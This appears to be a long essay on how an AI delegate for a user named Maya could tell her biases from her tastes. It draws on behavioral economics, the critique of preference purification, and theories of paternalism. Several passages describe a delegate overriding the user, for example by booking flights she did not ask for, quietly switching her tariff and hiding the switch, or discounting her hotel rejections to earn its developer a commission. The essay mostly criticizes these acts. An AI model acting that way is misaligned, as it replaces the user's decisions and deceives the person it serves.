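Chan and colleagues tried different kinds of bias in one set of simulations. Every kind except one based on loss aversion made behavior more informative than perfect rationality did, at some strength of the bias. But this depends on the program having the right description of the bias. When it treated biased people as rational apart from random errors, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess.

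In one example, a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby without noticing a larger one further away, and the program infers that the small one is nearly as good. A delegate could make the same mistake if Maya always buys from the first shop in her search results. The program often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if its estimate of the bias's strength was wrong. The delegate would still have to learn which type of bias Maya has from something other than her choices.

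### Attempts with language models

A more powerful model can't extract information that the choices don't contain. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a user who repeatedly picks among options, learns from the results, and misperceives some of them.

Suppose Maya eats at a restaurant that serves a good meal 60% of the time. She remembers 75% of its good meals as good, and also 15% of its bad ones. She therefore remembers a good meal

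0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 51%

of the time. Someone with a perfect memory, eating at a restaurant that is good 51% of the time, would learn exactly the same thing. If Maya's memory distorts every restaurant in this way, nobody can tell from where she eats whether her memory or her neighborhood is at fault. Biechy and colleagues tested statistical methods and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on simulated choices of this kind, and all of them did about as well as a coin toss. An observer that also saw how each choice turned out could tell the two users apart, so a delegate should record results as well as choices.

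The delegate could also test for confirmation bias by making the user's favorite option fail every time. Someone with this bias discounts evidence against what they already believe, so they will stick with the option longer than an unbiased person would. In the simulations, a reliable test took about 16 failures in a row. To test Maya's memory this way, a delegate might have to send her to 16 bad dinners, which would give her good reason to stop using it. Biechy and colleagues consider such a test far too disruptive for real users and say that observers should never fabricate failures.

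Other researchers use language models to supply the missing assumptions. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, studied how chatbots are trained from people's comparisons of two answers. They had a language model judge how likely each comparison was to reflect a cognitive bias, and gave the suspect ones less weight. They report that the resulting chatbot was more rational, even when the comparisons were strongly biased.

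This automates what Bernheim and Rangel call pruning, but which choices count depends on what the language model classifies as bias. A delegate using the same method on Maya's travel history might discount every trip on the night train because slow, expensive travel looks irrational.

Showing Maya such judgments would help. *From Weights to Words* (2026) finds that language models can give reasonable explanations of people's choices, and uses these explanations to label inferred preferences in words that people can read and edit. If her delegate had recorded "avoids flying because of anxiety", she could change it to "likes trains". However, she might accept a plausible but false explanation, particularly a flattering one.

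*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Evans and colleagues' approach to language-model agents. Estimating the agents' preferences and decision-making flaws together predicted new choices better than estimating preferences alone. That is a good reason to include flaws in a model of the user. But the maze experiments show that better prediction doesn't guarantee that the model has correctly separated preferences from flaws.

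### Evidence beyond the choice itself

Sometimes the only way to tell two explanations of a choice apart is to look at how the person decided. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet for one of two possible reasons. She may want the money and be relying on the strength of her cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and be relying on his confident manner.

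Researchers can look for that calculation in a language model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analyzes 200 attempts by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to move through a simple grid. In three of the failures it describes, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway, so a false belief about the wall could not explain the error.

Nobody can inspect Maya in this way, so her delegate needs indirect evidence. Her answers to its questions are also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to them. Each kind of evidence therefore helps only if the delegate assumes something about how that evidence relates to what she wants.

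If Maya can state both amounts and both dates when tested, misreading the offer probably isn't why she took the $100. This assumes that she used that knowledge when she chose. The American pedestrian in Britain could correctly say which way traffic comes from and still step in front of a car.

**Repeated choices** separate occasional slips from regular patterns, and they are more useful if the circumstances vary. If Maya takes immediate payments only when she is tired, tiredness may be distorting her choices. To conclude that, the delegate has to assume that what she wants doesn't change when she is tired. But money now may be worth more to her on a tiring day, because she can spend it on a taxi home. Repeated choices also can't distinguish a bias that affects her every time from a stable taste.

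Maya's stated reasons can help the delegate judge whether a choice was biased. "My rent is due" and "I couldn't resist" point to different explanations of the same choice. But her reasons are reliable only if she knows why she chose and is willing to say so. People are often blind to their own biases, and someone embarrassed about an impulse may prefer to mention the rent. The delegate can check some reasons against other facts, such as the date her rent is due.

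If Maya takes $100 now instead of $110 in a month, the delegate could ask her a month later whether she wishes she had waited. This assumes that she judges better afterward, which isn't obvious. By then the $100 is gone and the $110 would just be arriving, so she might say yes even if she was merely impatient, not biased. When she does wait, the delegate should also ask whether she wishes she had taken the money at once. If she regrets taking the early payments but doesn't regret waiting for the later ones, that would be better evidence of bias, though still not proof.

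These kinds of evidence are more convincing together because they rely on different assumptions. Suppose Maya knew the amounts, had planned to wait, gave no practical reason for changing her mind, and later regretted the change. The delegate would need a separate explanation for each of these facts to maintain that she was following her taste.

### Tastes erased and biases served

A delegate with the wrong model of Maya can mistake a taste for a bias and correct it, as when it books a flight instead of the night train. It can also mistake a bias for a taste and act on it, as when it keeps her video app running all evening because she always watches another episode.

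The cost of each mistake depends on the offer. Suppose Maya takes the immediate payment whenever a shop offers her one. If she is present-biased and would value both dates equally when planning, waiting for $110 instead of taking $100 gains her $10. If she is simply impatient, and a dollar in a month is worth 70 cents to her today, the $110 is worth $77 and waiting costs her $23. By the rule for factual errors, the delegate should wait only if it is more than 70% sure that she is biased, since 23 / (10 + 23) is about 0.7. If the later payment is $130, waiting gains her $30 or costs her $9, so the delegate needs to be only about 23% sure.

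Another hundred immediate payments wouldn't help the delegate estimate this probability, because both explanations predict that she will take the money every time. The delegate would learn more from a single choice made a year ahead.

A delegate also needs to know which bias caused the behavior. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, so a helpful delegate would set aside more time. If it instead attributed the missed deadline to a preference for immediate rewards, it might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

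Maya is more likely to notice when the delegate overrides one of her tastes than when it acts on one of her biases. She will complain when she finds a plane ticket in her inbox, but she may say nothing when the delegate does what she would have done anyway. A developer that relies on complaints will therefore correct overridden tastes more often than reproduced biases.

Both mistakes can also produce evidence that seems to confirm them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the purchases that people like the products. Similarly, if Maya's delegate books flights for a year, her travel history will show that she flies. A delegate should therefore keep its own choices separate from hers and not count a booking as her preference just because she didn't cancel it. If it has stopped booking the night train, it should sometimes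 offer her the train again.

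## Whether people have preferences free of bias

Every method for separating Maya's biases from her tastes assumes that she has an unbiased preference to find, because a delegate can correct her only by choosing what she would have chosen without the bias. She has one in the tariff case, where she wants the cheaper electricity. The health plans are less clear. Suppose nobody could find a flaw in her reasoning on either enrollment page, and she still picked Blue on one and Green on the other. A delegate that enrolled her in Green would then be choosing for her rather than correcting her choice.

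### Preference purification

Most economists who want to correct people's choices assume that people have unbiased preferences. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call these economists' method "preference purification", a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The economist treats a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, reconstructs the preferences the person would have acted on without errors in reasoning, and judges welfare by those preferences.

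The best-known version is in *Nudge* (2008), where Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They have in mind the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In their main example, the director of a cafeteria knows that customers take more of whatever she displays prominently. She can't simply give them what they would choose on their own, because their choices depend on where she puts the food. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should arrange it to make customers best off.

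The words "as judged by themselves" make this sound much milder than ordinary paternalism. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate overrules a real wish. The director is supposed to help adults avoid what they would recognize as a mistake, which requires that their judgments, once free of error, no longer depend on where the food stands. Infante and colleagues point out that Thaler and Sunstein assume this without defending it.

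Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker developed a version close to a delegate's task. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments. The patient's answers are inconsistent with expected utility theory. The doctor fits a model that allows for loss aversion and distorted probabilities, removes both, and chooses using the utilities that remain. A delegate that did this for Maya would estimate her loss weight at 2, replace it with 1, and accept the coin bet.

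Hausman holds a qualified form of the view. He denies that satisfying people's preferences is what makes their lives go well, but he thinks preferences are usually good evidence of what will benefit them, since people tend to have reasonable beliefs about this. Inattention, inertia and short-sightedness make the evidence worse, so economists should try to remove their effects before relying on it. Hausman also has doubts about nudges, because they can bypass a person's own reasoning. He accepts that sound reasoning may not rank every pair of options.

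### The agent inside the shell

The critique by Infante and colleagues runs as follows:

- Purified preferences can settle a conflict between someone's choices only if they don't themselves change with the context.
- Purification therefore assumes that everyone has a capacity to form consistent preferences through error-free reasoning, however inconsistent their actual choices are.
- Psychology gives no reason to believe in this capacity.
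- Even error-free reasoning could leave a person choosing differently in different contexts.
- So an inconsistency is not in itself evidence of a mistake, and there may be no purified preference to recover.

They call the assumed capacity the inner rational agent, and describe it as trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They claim that economists who purify preferences proceed as if people were built this way, but have since acknowledged that nobody believes this literally.

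A customer takes the cake when it is in front and the fruit when the fruit is in front, because prominent food attracts attention. That mechanism explains both choices, and calling one of them correct adds nothing to the psychological explanation. A psychologist would also have to explain why another customer chose the same food wherever it was placed.

Some economists might identify the inner agent with system 2, the slow and reflective part of the mind. Infante and colleagues doubt that system 2 could be this agent. It evolved later than the fast, automatic system 1 and mainly helps when system 1 runs into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to make consistent decisions by itself. This challenges the model of the video app, in which Kleinberg and colleagues simply assume that system 2's preferences are the person's own.

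An economist could reasonably reply that purification is meant to evaluate choices, not explain them, so it doesn't need a place in psychological theory. But that reply leaves open what a person would choose if they reasoned flawlessly, which is the subject of the critics' main thought experiment.

### The flawless reasoner

Thaler and Sunstein mock the idea that real people have Albert Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Mahatma Gandhi's willpower. Infante and colleagues imagine a man, SuperReasoner, who has all three and also knows everything in every publication and database. He is otherwise identical to an ordinary man called Joe.

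In the cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is displayed more prominently, and would pay a little extra for it. The director wants to serve Joe's purified preference, so she needs to know what SuperReasoner would take and whether his choice would depend on the display.

Someone who picks whichever food is at the front may still have consistent preferences, because he may not see the same two options each time. One day he chooses between cake at the front and an apple at the back, and the next day between an apple at the front and cake at the back. If these are four different options, he can prefer the one at the front each day without contradicting himself. Decision theory doesn't settle which descriptions refer to the same option, a point that Infante and colleagues take from the economist Michael Bacharach.

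This argument will not persuade anyone who already regards the display as irrelevant, so they also give another that accepts this view. In this version, SuperReasoner can't judge the cake to be better because it is at the front. He knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If some formula combined health and enjoyment into a single score, he could calculate it at once. But nobody has shown that such a formula must exist. If there isn't one, his reasoning could leave open whether the cake or the fruit is better.

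SuperReasoner still has Joe's feelings, so he is drawn to whatever is in front of him. He has the willpower to resist if he concludes that the other option is better, but he hasn't concluded that. Following his inclination violates no principle of sound reasoning, so his choices can depend on the display just as Joe's do.

Infante and colleagues doubt that a rational person must be able to rank all the options, and they argue that even if this were true, it wouldn't help the director. SuperReasoner would have to invent any missing preference, perhaps arbitrarily. The director may have no way to discover which one he would invent, and it would hardly count as a preference that Joe already had.

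A person also doesn't need a complete ranking of their options to avoid exploitation. For example, a broker who charges for each change of plan can't exploit someone who never exchanges what they have.

The thought experiment shows that flawless reasoning could leave a choice open, but not how often this happens, because it assumes that nothing settles the choice between cake and fruit. If Joe were diabetic and wanted above all to stay well, SuperReasoner would take the fruit wherever it was placed.

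### How Savage corrected himself

The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, once had to decide which of two choices he had made was the mistake. Each was a choice between gambles in which one ticket drawn from 100 determines the prize.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
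| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. This is the Allais pattern, which violates his own theory. When he laid out the prizes this way, he saw that tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice. On the other 11 tickets, Gamble 1 is the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is the same as Gamble 4.

He then asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2,500,000. He decided he wouldn't, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

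Infante and colleagues do not object to what Savage did, but they deny that he discovered what he had preferred all along. He could have been just as consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. His answer to the extra question was one more inclination, which he happened to trust more than the others.

They also ask what the original error was. People who choose as Savage first did behave *as if* they misjudged the probabilities, and the method for the unconscious patient treats this as a bias to remove. But these people have just been told the probabilities, and if asked how likely a 1% outcome is, they will say 1%. A delegate that found the Allais pattern in Maya's choices could make them consistent by making her either more or less cautious, but it would have no false belief of hers to justify either correction.

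### Hausman's reply and Joe's mirror

Hausman replied that his account does not need an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts about the actual Joe are enough to show that he would rather have the fruit.

In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues reply by extending the story. Joe also values life's small pleasures and thinks people can stick too rigidly to past resolutions. Looking at his waistline in the mirror, when he isn't hungry, he regrets eating the cake. But if he'd had only enough money for the fruit, he would have regretted missing the cake while he was in the cafeteria. Hausman's argument works only if Joe is right at the mirror and wrong in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self may not help, because his answer could depend on where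 he is when he gives it.

This is a problem for a delegate that uses regret to detect bias. If it asks Maya about the refund only when she is checking her savings, she will mostly say that she should have waited. It should also ask her when she has something to spend the money on. If she regrets taking the $100 in both settings, that is much better evidence of a mistake.

Hausman also suggested finding people's real preferences with experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues respond that psychologists have not found a presentation that is clearly unbiased. For some pairs of options, people choose one when asked which they want, but put a higher price on the other when asked what each is worth. If a delegate asked Maya which of two hotels she prefers and then how much she would pay for each, it could therefore get opposite rankings, and neither question is obviously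 misleading.

### Purification without an inner agent

Johanna Thoma accepts much of this critique but thinks economists can still evaluate options by people's own interests. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2020) begins with a dilemma about what purified preferences are. If they are already in people's minds, then people who choose inconsistently are always acting against their own better judgment. That may be true of someone on a sugar binge, but it is a poor description of someone with the Allais pattern, who feels no such conflict.

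If purified preferences are only the ones a person *would* have in better conditions, they may have little to do with what the person wants. In Thoma's example, someone who already had all public information might lose the desire to read and learn. If that were true of Maya, a delegate that followed her purified preferences would cancel her book orders even though she still wants the books.

Thoma's solution starts from what people want from the options, which she calls their direct desires. Maya wants low premiums and protection from large bills, and she forms a preference between Blue and Green only when she has to weigh these against each other. Her choice is mistaken if it rests on a misunderstanding of what the plans would do for her. If she understands both plans and her choice still varies, her desires are probably not precise enough to determine a ranking, and either choice is an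 acceptable way to weigh them.

On this view, Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation doesn't assume an inner agent. It ranks one plan above another when every acceptable way of weighing Maya's desires favors the first, and otherwise leaves them unranked. Thoma accepts that correcting mistakes about means is still paternalism, and that some people's reasons for opposing paternalism would rule out such corrections.

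The philosopher Lukas Beck defends a more ambitious form of purification, which requires only that a person's attitudes be coherent. Suppose Maya intends to save $200 a month, believes she can do so only by cooking at home, and intends to eat out every night. These attitudes are incoherent, whatever psychological process produced them. Her purified preferences are those of a coherent Maya who is otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. Beck's account doesn't assume that this coherent Maya exists inside her.

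However, there can be more than one way to make Maya's preferences coherent. She could give up eating out or give up saving, and each takes only one change. Beck would break such ties with general knowledge about what is good for people, so a delegate might reason that savings usually help. That is sensible, but the delegate would no longer be relying only on Maya's own judgment.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, makes this the central objection to purification. Even if Maya ought to have consistent preferences, it doesn't follow that an observer can work out which ones she ought to have. Suppose she is comparing three flats:

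| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Near |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

If she prefers whichever of two flats is better on more counts, she picks D over C, E over D, and C over E. These preferences form a cycle, so at least one has to change, but there may be nothing in her attitudes that determines which.

Calling her indifferent doesn't solve this. If she were exactly indifferent between C and D, she should prefer a slightly larger version of D to C. More likely, her desires don't settle the choice over a range of sizes. Some desires are also vague. If Maya wants tasteful fixtures, replacing one ornate door handle will never turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one, though replacing every fixture would.

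Thoma warns that an observer who ignores this will correct too much. If Maya leans toward one flat today and another tomorrow, and changing her mind does her no harm, a delegate that holds her to the first doesn't protect her interests. The observer can also substitute their own values where the person has no settled preference. Thoma notes that advocates of nudging tend to assume people really prefer the healthier option, and that the method for the unconscious patient imposes neutrality about risk. There may be good reasons for both, but those reasons are not facts about the person.

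Her argument applies only to unsettled attitudes, which people can settle. If Maya starts losing deposits because she keeps changing her mind, she has a reason to pick a flat and stick with it. Her delegate has a preference to follow only once she has decided.

### Why economists have to choose a principle

Lecouteux, one of the three critics, and Ivan Mitrouchev turned the problem into an impossibility result in *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*. It concerns four principles, which can be stated for Maya:

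- **Normative individualism:** one option can be better for her than another only if she would choose it in at least one context, and it must be better if she would choose it in all of them.
- **Choice context-independence:** her choices don't change with the context.
- **Normative context-independence:** what is better for her doesn't change with the context.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** in each context, whatever she chooses there is better for her there.

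The other three principles are consistent with one another if her choices never change. For example, if she picks Blue on every page, normative individualism implies that Blue is better for her, and the remaining two principles are compatible with that.

Maya picks Blue with the label and Green without it. Under consumer sovereignty, Blue is better for her on the first page and Green is better on the second. Under normative context-independence, a plan that is better for her on one page must also be better on the other. An economist has to give up one of these principles, and normative individualism doesn't settle which, because she chooses each plan in some context. Purification requires normative context-independence, which is hard to justify by her choices when they vary so much. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev cautiously conclude that a general method for inferring true preferences may be impossible.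 That would still allow corrections in particular cases, such as when Maya has misread a premium.

In a later article, *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) argue that economists should therefore state which values they rely on. Bernheim and Rangel make no judgment where acceptable choices conflict. Glenn Harrison and Don Ross estimate a person's preferences from simple laboratory choices and treat some departures from those preferences elsewhere as errors. Daniel Kahneman once proposed adding up the pleasure and pain of each moment, even if the total differed from how people remembered the experience. These methods can recommend different options to the same person, and data on choices can't determine which method is right.

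Deciding which features of a choice are relevant is an even earlier value judgment. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev imagine a voter who supports a politician named Smith. The voter knows Smith's policies but doesn't realize that Smith's visibility on social media also influences him, or that Smith's team inflated it. An economist might call the visibility irrelevant and the manipulation relevant. But if the voter regards the manipulation as acceptable campaigning, the economist has misjudged what matters to him.

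Their alternative is a weaker form of consumer sovereignty that they call consumer autonomy. Under it, an economist should defer to a choice only if the person knows about every irrelevant feature that influences it and accepts that influence. Knowledge alone isn't enough, because people with an addiction may know exactly what triggers it and wish that it didn't. The economist tries to make people aware of what affects their choices, and stops trying to calculate what they would choose without those influences.

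A delegate can do this by pointing out the label's effect to Maya. If she says she likes staying with a familiar plan, she has accepted the label's influence, and the delegate has less reason to discount it. But the delegate still has to decide which influences to mention. Listing every font and color on the page would waste her time, but leaving something out could affect her choice.

### The same doubt in AI research

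Some AI researchers have reached similar conclusions by asking what a developer should align a system to. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. Two values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both, as with SuperReasoner's health and enjoyment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rational people must obey expected utility theory. They propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and negotiated by the people it affects.

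For a personal delegate, this changes the question from what Maya really prefers to how a good delegate should act when her preferences are unclear. A human assistant faces the same uncertainty and can still do the job well by checking before large purchases and keeping a record of decisions. But standards for the role don't determine whether Maya should have Blue or Green.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) raises a more practical worry that "corrections" for bias could become a way to remove inconvenient feedback. Suppose a delegate's developer earns a commission from a hotel chain, and Maya keeps rejecting its hotels. The developer could classify her rejections as a bias toward familiar places and discount them. If she has no purified preference to compare the correction with, nobody can show that it is inaccurate.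 The developer would at least have to say which error it thinks she made, and she could then dispute it.

### What a delegate can still correct

Infante and colleagues make an exception for cases like Maya's tariff. When suppliers sell identical electricity, their tariffs can be ranked by total price, however a customer perceives them, so it is reasonable to call choosing the more expensive one a mistake. The same goes for choosing the Red health plan over Green, but not for choosing between cake and fruit, or between a mug and $5, because those options have no such ranking.

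Framing and timing effects often involve a simple mistake too, such as Maya overlooking a premium or overestimating how often she will go to the gym. The delegate should look for such a mistake first and give her the facts. If her choices then agree, the mistake caused the inconsistency. If she understands everything and still picks Blue on one page and Green on the other, there may be no further fact to guide a correction.

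The same is true of some conflicts between Maya's plan and her choice on the day. If she knows she will be tired tomorrow, has stayed up late many times before, and still wants another hour of videos, the delegate can't justify holding her to the plan by claiming that she has misunderstood something. It needs another reason, such as a request from her to do so.

The delegate has to enroll Maya in one of the plans even where there is no right answer. Infante and colleagues suggest thinking of such decisions as "regularization". For example, an economist who maps unemployment needs one home address for every job seeker, although some have two homes and others have none. The economist assigns these people an address by some rule, without claiming to have discovered where they really live.

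A delegate could likewise keep Maya on Blue because she is already on it, and record the decision as a tie-break. If it instead records "Maya prefers Blue", it may treat it as an error when she picks Green next year. The note "Kept Blue because her choices conflicted" would give it no reason to overrule her.

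## When correction becomes paternalism

A delegate that keeps Maya on Blue as a tie-break decides a question her own choices left open. If she had picked Blue herself and the delegate enrolled her in Green for her own good, she could fairly call that paternalistic. She could say the same of any correction, but the complaint would not always be fair.

### What makes an act paternalistic

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin analyzes the idea into three conditions. One party acts paternalistically toward another when

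- the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy,
- the other person has not consented to it, and
- the only reason for it is the belief that it will make that person better off or promote their interests or values.

A delegate that refuses to send Maya's angry email because it would hurt the recipient is not being paternalistic, since it isn't acting for Maya's good. A delegate that books a hotel because the hotel pays its developer a commission isn't being paternalistic either, though Maya could object on other grounds. Dworkin also distinguishes acting without someone's consent from acting against their will. If the delegate quietly moves Maya to Standard and she never notices, she has neither objected nor consented.

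Interference is the hardest condition to apply here. Maya can't dismiss a government that fines her or bans what she wants, but she hired her delegate, can switch it off, and remains free to sign up for Saver herself. Dworkin describes a father who doesn't trust one child to manage money, so he leaves money to a sibling to use in that child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that the father interfered with the child's liberty.

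Maya's case differs because the money is hers. When she tells the delegate to choose Saver, the delegate controls whether her decision takes effect. If it signs her up for Standard instead, it has interfered, much as a secretary would by mailing a different letter from the one Maya dictated. Her power to fire the secretary doesn't help her until she finds out about the switch. If the delegate then tells her only that her contract is renewed, it also withholds information she has a right to, which Dworkin counts as a clear case of interference.

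But if she says only "sort out my electricity", she hasn't made a decision about tariffs that the delegate could interfere with. The delegate is just doing its job when it chooses Standard, even if she would have picked Saver.

A delegate can still be paternalistic when a request is open. Suppose Maya asks for a ticket to her parents' town without mentioning trains. The delegate knows that she loves the night train but books a flight because it calculates that she ought to save time. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that covers this case, one that includes interfering with someone's decision-making and acting against, or without regard for, their values and preferences. This definition suits delegates better because, under the narrow one, a delegate could avoid the charge of paternalism by never asking its user what she wants.

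A delegate can also openly refuse to buy cigarettes, which leaves an informed smoker free to buy them at a shop. If it spends the smoker's money on nicotine gum instead, it replaces the smoker's choice with its own. An open refusal is much closer to the father's decision about his own money, at least while cigarettes remain easy to buy elsewhere.

### Means and ends, soft and hard

Means paternalism overrides how a person pursues a goal, while ends paternalism overrides the goal itself. Dworkin illustrates the difference with two people about to jump out of a window. One believes he will float to the ground. The other knows he will fall but thinks it is important to be spontaneous. A means paternalist would restrain only the one who expects to float.

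Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, compares means paternalism to a GPS, which accepts the driver's destination and suggests a route. He finds a GPS that forces the car to take the best route less attractive, because the driver may enjoy the scenery on a longer one. A delegate is closer to this coercive GPS, since it carries out the trip as well as planning it. It could override Maya's preference for the night train in the same way that the coercive GPS overrides the driver's preference for the scenic route.

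Sunstein doubts that giving people accurate information is paternalistic, because it leaves the choice to them. By this standard, telling Maya the true monthly charges isn't paternalism. Selective information is more questionable. Sunstein points out that a government that requires fuel-economy labels on cars, but no labels for acceleration or style, draws attention to one concern over others. Similarly, a delegate that always reports the price and duration of a journey, but never whether Maya could sleep or see the mountains, might gradually lead her to prefer flying.

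The line between means and ends also depends on how broadly we describe a goal. If Maya's goal is for her life to go well, every correction concerns only means, but if her goal is to watch this video now, almost any correction overrides an end. Sunstein thinks present bias makes the means-ends question intractable, and proposes asking what promotes a person's welfare over time. That may work for a government choosing a policy, but a delegate deciding whether to switch off Maya's app would still face the original disagreement, because Maya weighs her welfare differently on Sunday and Wednesday.

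"Soft" and "hard" paternalism each have two meanings in this literature. For philosophers, soft paternalism allows interference only to ensure that a choice is informed and voluntary. A soft paternalist who stops the man at Mill's unsafe bridge must let him cross once it is clear he knows the danger. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. Sunstein instead calls paternalism hard when it imposes material costs on a choice and soft when it doesn't, and suggests treating the difference as a matter of degree.

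Both meanings are useful for delegates, but they can conflict. If Maya wrongly thinks a seat reservation is compulsory and the delegate skips it without asking, the correction is soft by the philosophers' standard, because her choice rested on a false belief. But if the delegate is wrong, she may have to spend $180 on a new ticket. So the delegate should sometimes check with her before making a correction, even one that fully respects her aims.

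### Where the line falls

Corrections differ in how much of its own judgment the delegate has to add to what Maya has chosen or said.

| Correction | Example | What the delegate has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a belief | Choosing Standard because Saver's monthly charge is $30 | Whether the fact is true and matters to her aim |
| Removing an effect of presentation | Disregarding the "current plan" label | Which features of the page shouldn't count, and what she would choose without them |
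| Siding with one of two conflicting choices | Waiting for the later refund, as she had planned | Which of her choices has more authority |
| Replacing a consistent choice | Accepting the coin bet that she always refuses | What is good for her, against everything she has chosen |

The second row includes cases of both correction and paternalism. Correcting Maya means removing an error, so the delegate should be able to identify the error and explain it so that she would agree her choice fails by her own standards. It can do that if the label made her overlook Green's premium, but not if she saw both premiums and her choice still depends on which page she sees. Choosing Green would then mean ranking the plans for her, and calling it what she "really" wants would hide that the ranking was the delegate's.

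If the delegate follows Maya's plan instead of her choice on the day, it imposes its own judgment on her, unless she asked it to hold her to the plan. The plan and the choice are both hers, but the decision to put one ahead of the other is the delegate's.

Others would put the line much further down the table. The philosopher Sarah Conly defends coercive paternalism when its benefits outweigh its harms. According to Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, her view is that it is odd to insist on leaving people free to make mistakes that damage or endanger their lives. The argument is most persuasive for seat belts and retirement savings, where errors can be disastrous and hard to reverse, but most of a delegate's decisions have much smaller stakes. The harms also include whatever Maya loses by not deciding for herself. Mill thought a person's way of arranging their life is best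 because it is their own, even if another would be better in itself. If that is even partly true, a correction that saves her $5 may leave her worse off.

Maya's four choices fall on both sides of the line:

- **Electricity tariff.** The delegate can choose Standard if she left the decision open. If she asked for Saver, it should tell her about the charges first, and sign her up for Saver if she still wants it.
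- **Health plan.** Unless the label made her miss something, moving her to Green is paternalistic if she has chosen Blue, and a tie-break if she hasn't chosen.
- **Refund.** If she asks for the $100 now and knows what she is giving up, refusing it for her own good is paternalistic. If she only asked the delegate to deal with the refund, it has to pick one of the payments, and either is defensible.
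- **Coin bet.** Accepting a single bet replaces a consistent choice. But if her friend offers three tosses and she would accept them as a package, the delegate can take the package without overruling her.

In the last two cases, the delegate will sometimes pass up money that an impartial observer would have taken. This follows from drawing the line here, and a user who objects can give the delegate more authority.

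### Sunstein's choice engines

*Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) makes the most prominent case for letting AI help people overcome their biases. It starts from what economists call internalities, the harm people do to their future selves through poor information or bias. An AI "choice engine" could reduce this harm, saving people money and time and protecting their health. Because people care about different things, Sunstein wants the engines to be highly personalized and to leave people a lot of freedom.

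Personalization answers an old objection to paternalism. A government that discourages sugary drinks treats someone who loves them the same as someone who drinks them on impulse and regrets it. A system that knows both people could help only the one who regrets it.

*Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) adds that engines might take account of harm to others, and might even require consumers to do so. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) places the idea in the liberal tradition of Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly because they thought individuals know their own circumstances best. It argues that a choice engine can respect people's autonomy and dignity while helping them with missing information and bias. All three papers also warn that self-interested companies could use the engines to exploit consumers. The two from 2024 add that an engine might have its own biases,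 including some never seen in people.

His argument applies only partly to delegates. The user of a choice engine sees a recommendation and can reject it, but a delegate's choice takes effect unless the user steps in, as with automatic enrollment in a pension plan. Maya may never see the alternatives, and her freedom to choose otherwise protects her less if she doesn't know there was a choice.

Sunstein could reply that Maya chose to have a delegate. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he distinguishes making choices from choosing whether to make them, and argues that respecting someone's wish not to choose is the opposite of paternalism. This is a good defense of delegation, but a wish not to choose isn't necessarily a wish to be corrected. Maya may only want her usual choices made with less effort.

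The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* criticizes *Liberal AI* on two main grounds. One is that people develop judgment by exercising it. Mill compared mental and moral faculties to muscles, and Hayek, on the institute's reading, thought people create much of their knowledge by making choices and living with the results. Someone who accepts an engine's advice for ten years keeps all their options but loses the ability to assess them. The essay cites a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students who practiced with ChatGPT did 48% better on practice problems and 17% worse on a later exam without it.

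This is a serious worry, but it applies just as much to a delegate that copies. Maya gets no practice at comparing tariffs whether the delegate picks Saver or Standard. The worry is therefore a reason for her to keep some decisions for herself, but not to prefer copying for the ones she delegates. Students are also supposed to learn mathematics, while few people would regret losing the ability to read tariff sheets. In the same study, a version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

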